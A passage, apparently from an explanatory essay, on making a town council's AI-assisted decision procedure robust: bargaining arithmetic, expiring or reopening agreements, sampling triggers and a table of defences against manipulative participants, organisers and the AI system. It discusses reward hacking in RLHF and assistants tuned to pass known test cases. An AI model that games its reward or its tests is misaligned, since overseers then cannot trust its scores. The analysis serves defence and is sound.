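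In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that some developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Their own method instead steers training away from places where a small change in the model changes the reward sharply, because sharp peaks in reward are often errors. It worked better than the penalty in their experiments on human feedback and mathematics. But they don't show that it avoids errors spread over a broad, flat region, and a vague promise that scores well in every rewording might be an error of that kind.

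### Terms that expire or reopen

Some mistakes will get past every test, so the agreement needs a way to change. Suppose the label on local firms sways more residents than anyone expected, so that the compromise is worth 8 to shopkeepers and 5 to householders. A smaller label would be worth 7 to each. If the agreement expires after a year and both sides will again have no assistant unless they agree, the smaller label wins, with a Nash product of 5 × 3 = 15 against 6 × 1 = 6 for the present one. If the old rule instead stays in force until both sides accept a change, shopkeepers will block the smaller label, because its value to them is 7 rather than 8.

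Letting the agreement expire corrects the error, but it also lets everyone bargain again. Suppose the label had worked as expected, but the council had meanwhile closed the telephone helpline, lowering householders' fallback from 4 to 1. Putting local firms first would now beat the compromise by 28 to 24. Shopkeepers who foresee this have a reason to let the agreement lapse. The council can remove that incentive by keeping the helpline open, or by committing in advance to use the old fallback in any new calculation. The commitment has to bind both sides, since householders with no helpline might accept worse terms anyway.

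Reopening can also undermine a voting rule that is safe in a single round. In the vote on how much more local firms may charge, the resident who wants 40% can't gain by exaggerating, because the council uses the median. But if the council starts next year's discussion at the midpoint between this year's lowest and highest votes, he can vote for 80%. This year's median stays at 10%, but next year's starting point moves from 20% to 40%.

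The council must also decide who can reopen a rule. If 50 complaints are enough, any group with 50 members can reopen it whenever the group's bargaining position is strong. A trigger based on randomly chosen cases is harder to manipulate. For example, the council could reopen the rule if residents reject more than 10 of 200 sampled answers. It would then reopen a rule that fails 3% of the time in about 4% of reviews, and would reopen a rule that fails 8% of the time in more than 90% of reviews. A small group with a serious grievance might never reach this threshold, so individual residents also need a right of appeal. Organised groups have less to gain from an appeal if it corrects only the person's own case.

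### Defences that weaken one another

Publishing the procedure makes it more legitimate, because residents can check that the council followed it, but it also makes lying safer. Shopkeepers gain 3 by understating how much they value the compromise if householders have the values in the original table. But suppose householders gain 0.2 from "local firms first", 2 from the compromise and 5 from "price order only". The lie then makes "price order only" win, and shopkeepers lose 3. If shopkeepers think both sets of values are equally likely, they expect to gain nothing by lying. They could remove the risk by reading the householders' answers first, which is another reason to publish the answers only after the vote.

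Tests have a similar problem, because engineers who know which cases the reviewer will use can train the assistant to handle those and little else. The reviewer should keep new cases secret until the test is over, then publish them and write others for next time. Residents have to trust the reviewer in the meantime, so the council shouldn't appoint or dismiss that person.

The table includes defences from earlier stages of the town's work. No single defence covers all three kinds of gamer. A town with little money should probably start with a fixed fallback, a public draw of participants and a fresh sample of 200, because these are cheap and address different gamers.

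| Defence | Participants | AI system | Organiser | Leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule, random dictatorship or payments | Stops lone liars | No effect | No effect | Duplicate accounts; choice of options | Ignores strong feelings, misses shared second choices or favours the rich |
| Random selection of participants | Limits campaigns | No effect | Limits packing if the draw is public | Uneven response rates | May leave out small groups |
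| Fixed fallback | Stops exaggerated fallbacks | Removes the gain from running down the fallback | Adds to the organiser's power | Lies about the options | Goes out of date |
| Fresh respondents, in steps | No effect | Detects overrated texts | Exposes inflated predictions | Rare harms; shared misreadings | At least 200 new people per step |
| Changed lists, wording and samples | Detects some flooding | Detects reliance on wording | Exposes influence over the outcome | Options missing from every version | Large samples for small effects |
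| Quantilisation | Fails if they supply many drafts | Limits expected harm | Depends on an honest trusted source | Long chains of decisions | Gives up the best drafts |
| Early stopping | No effect | Prevents decline if the error bound is right | No effect | A wrong bound | Loses some real improvement |
| Reference-model penalty | No effect | Limits light-tailed errors | No effect | Heavy tails; inherited faults | Slower training |
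| Expiry, reopening and appeal | Gives them a new chance to bargain | Repairs gaps after use | Corrects biased terms if others can trigger it | Harm done before the review | Repeated negotiation |
| Publishing the rule and, later, the answers | Helps them plan lies | No effect | Exposes rigging | Biased choice of options | Makes later rounds easier to manipulate |
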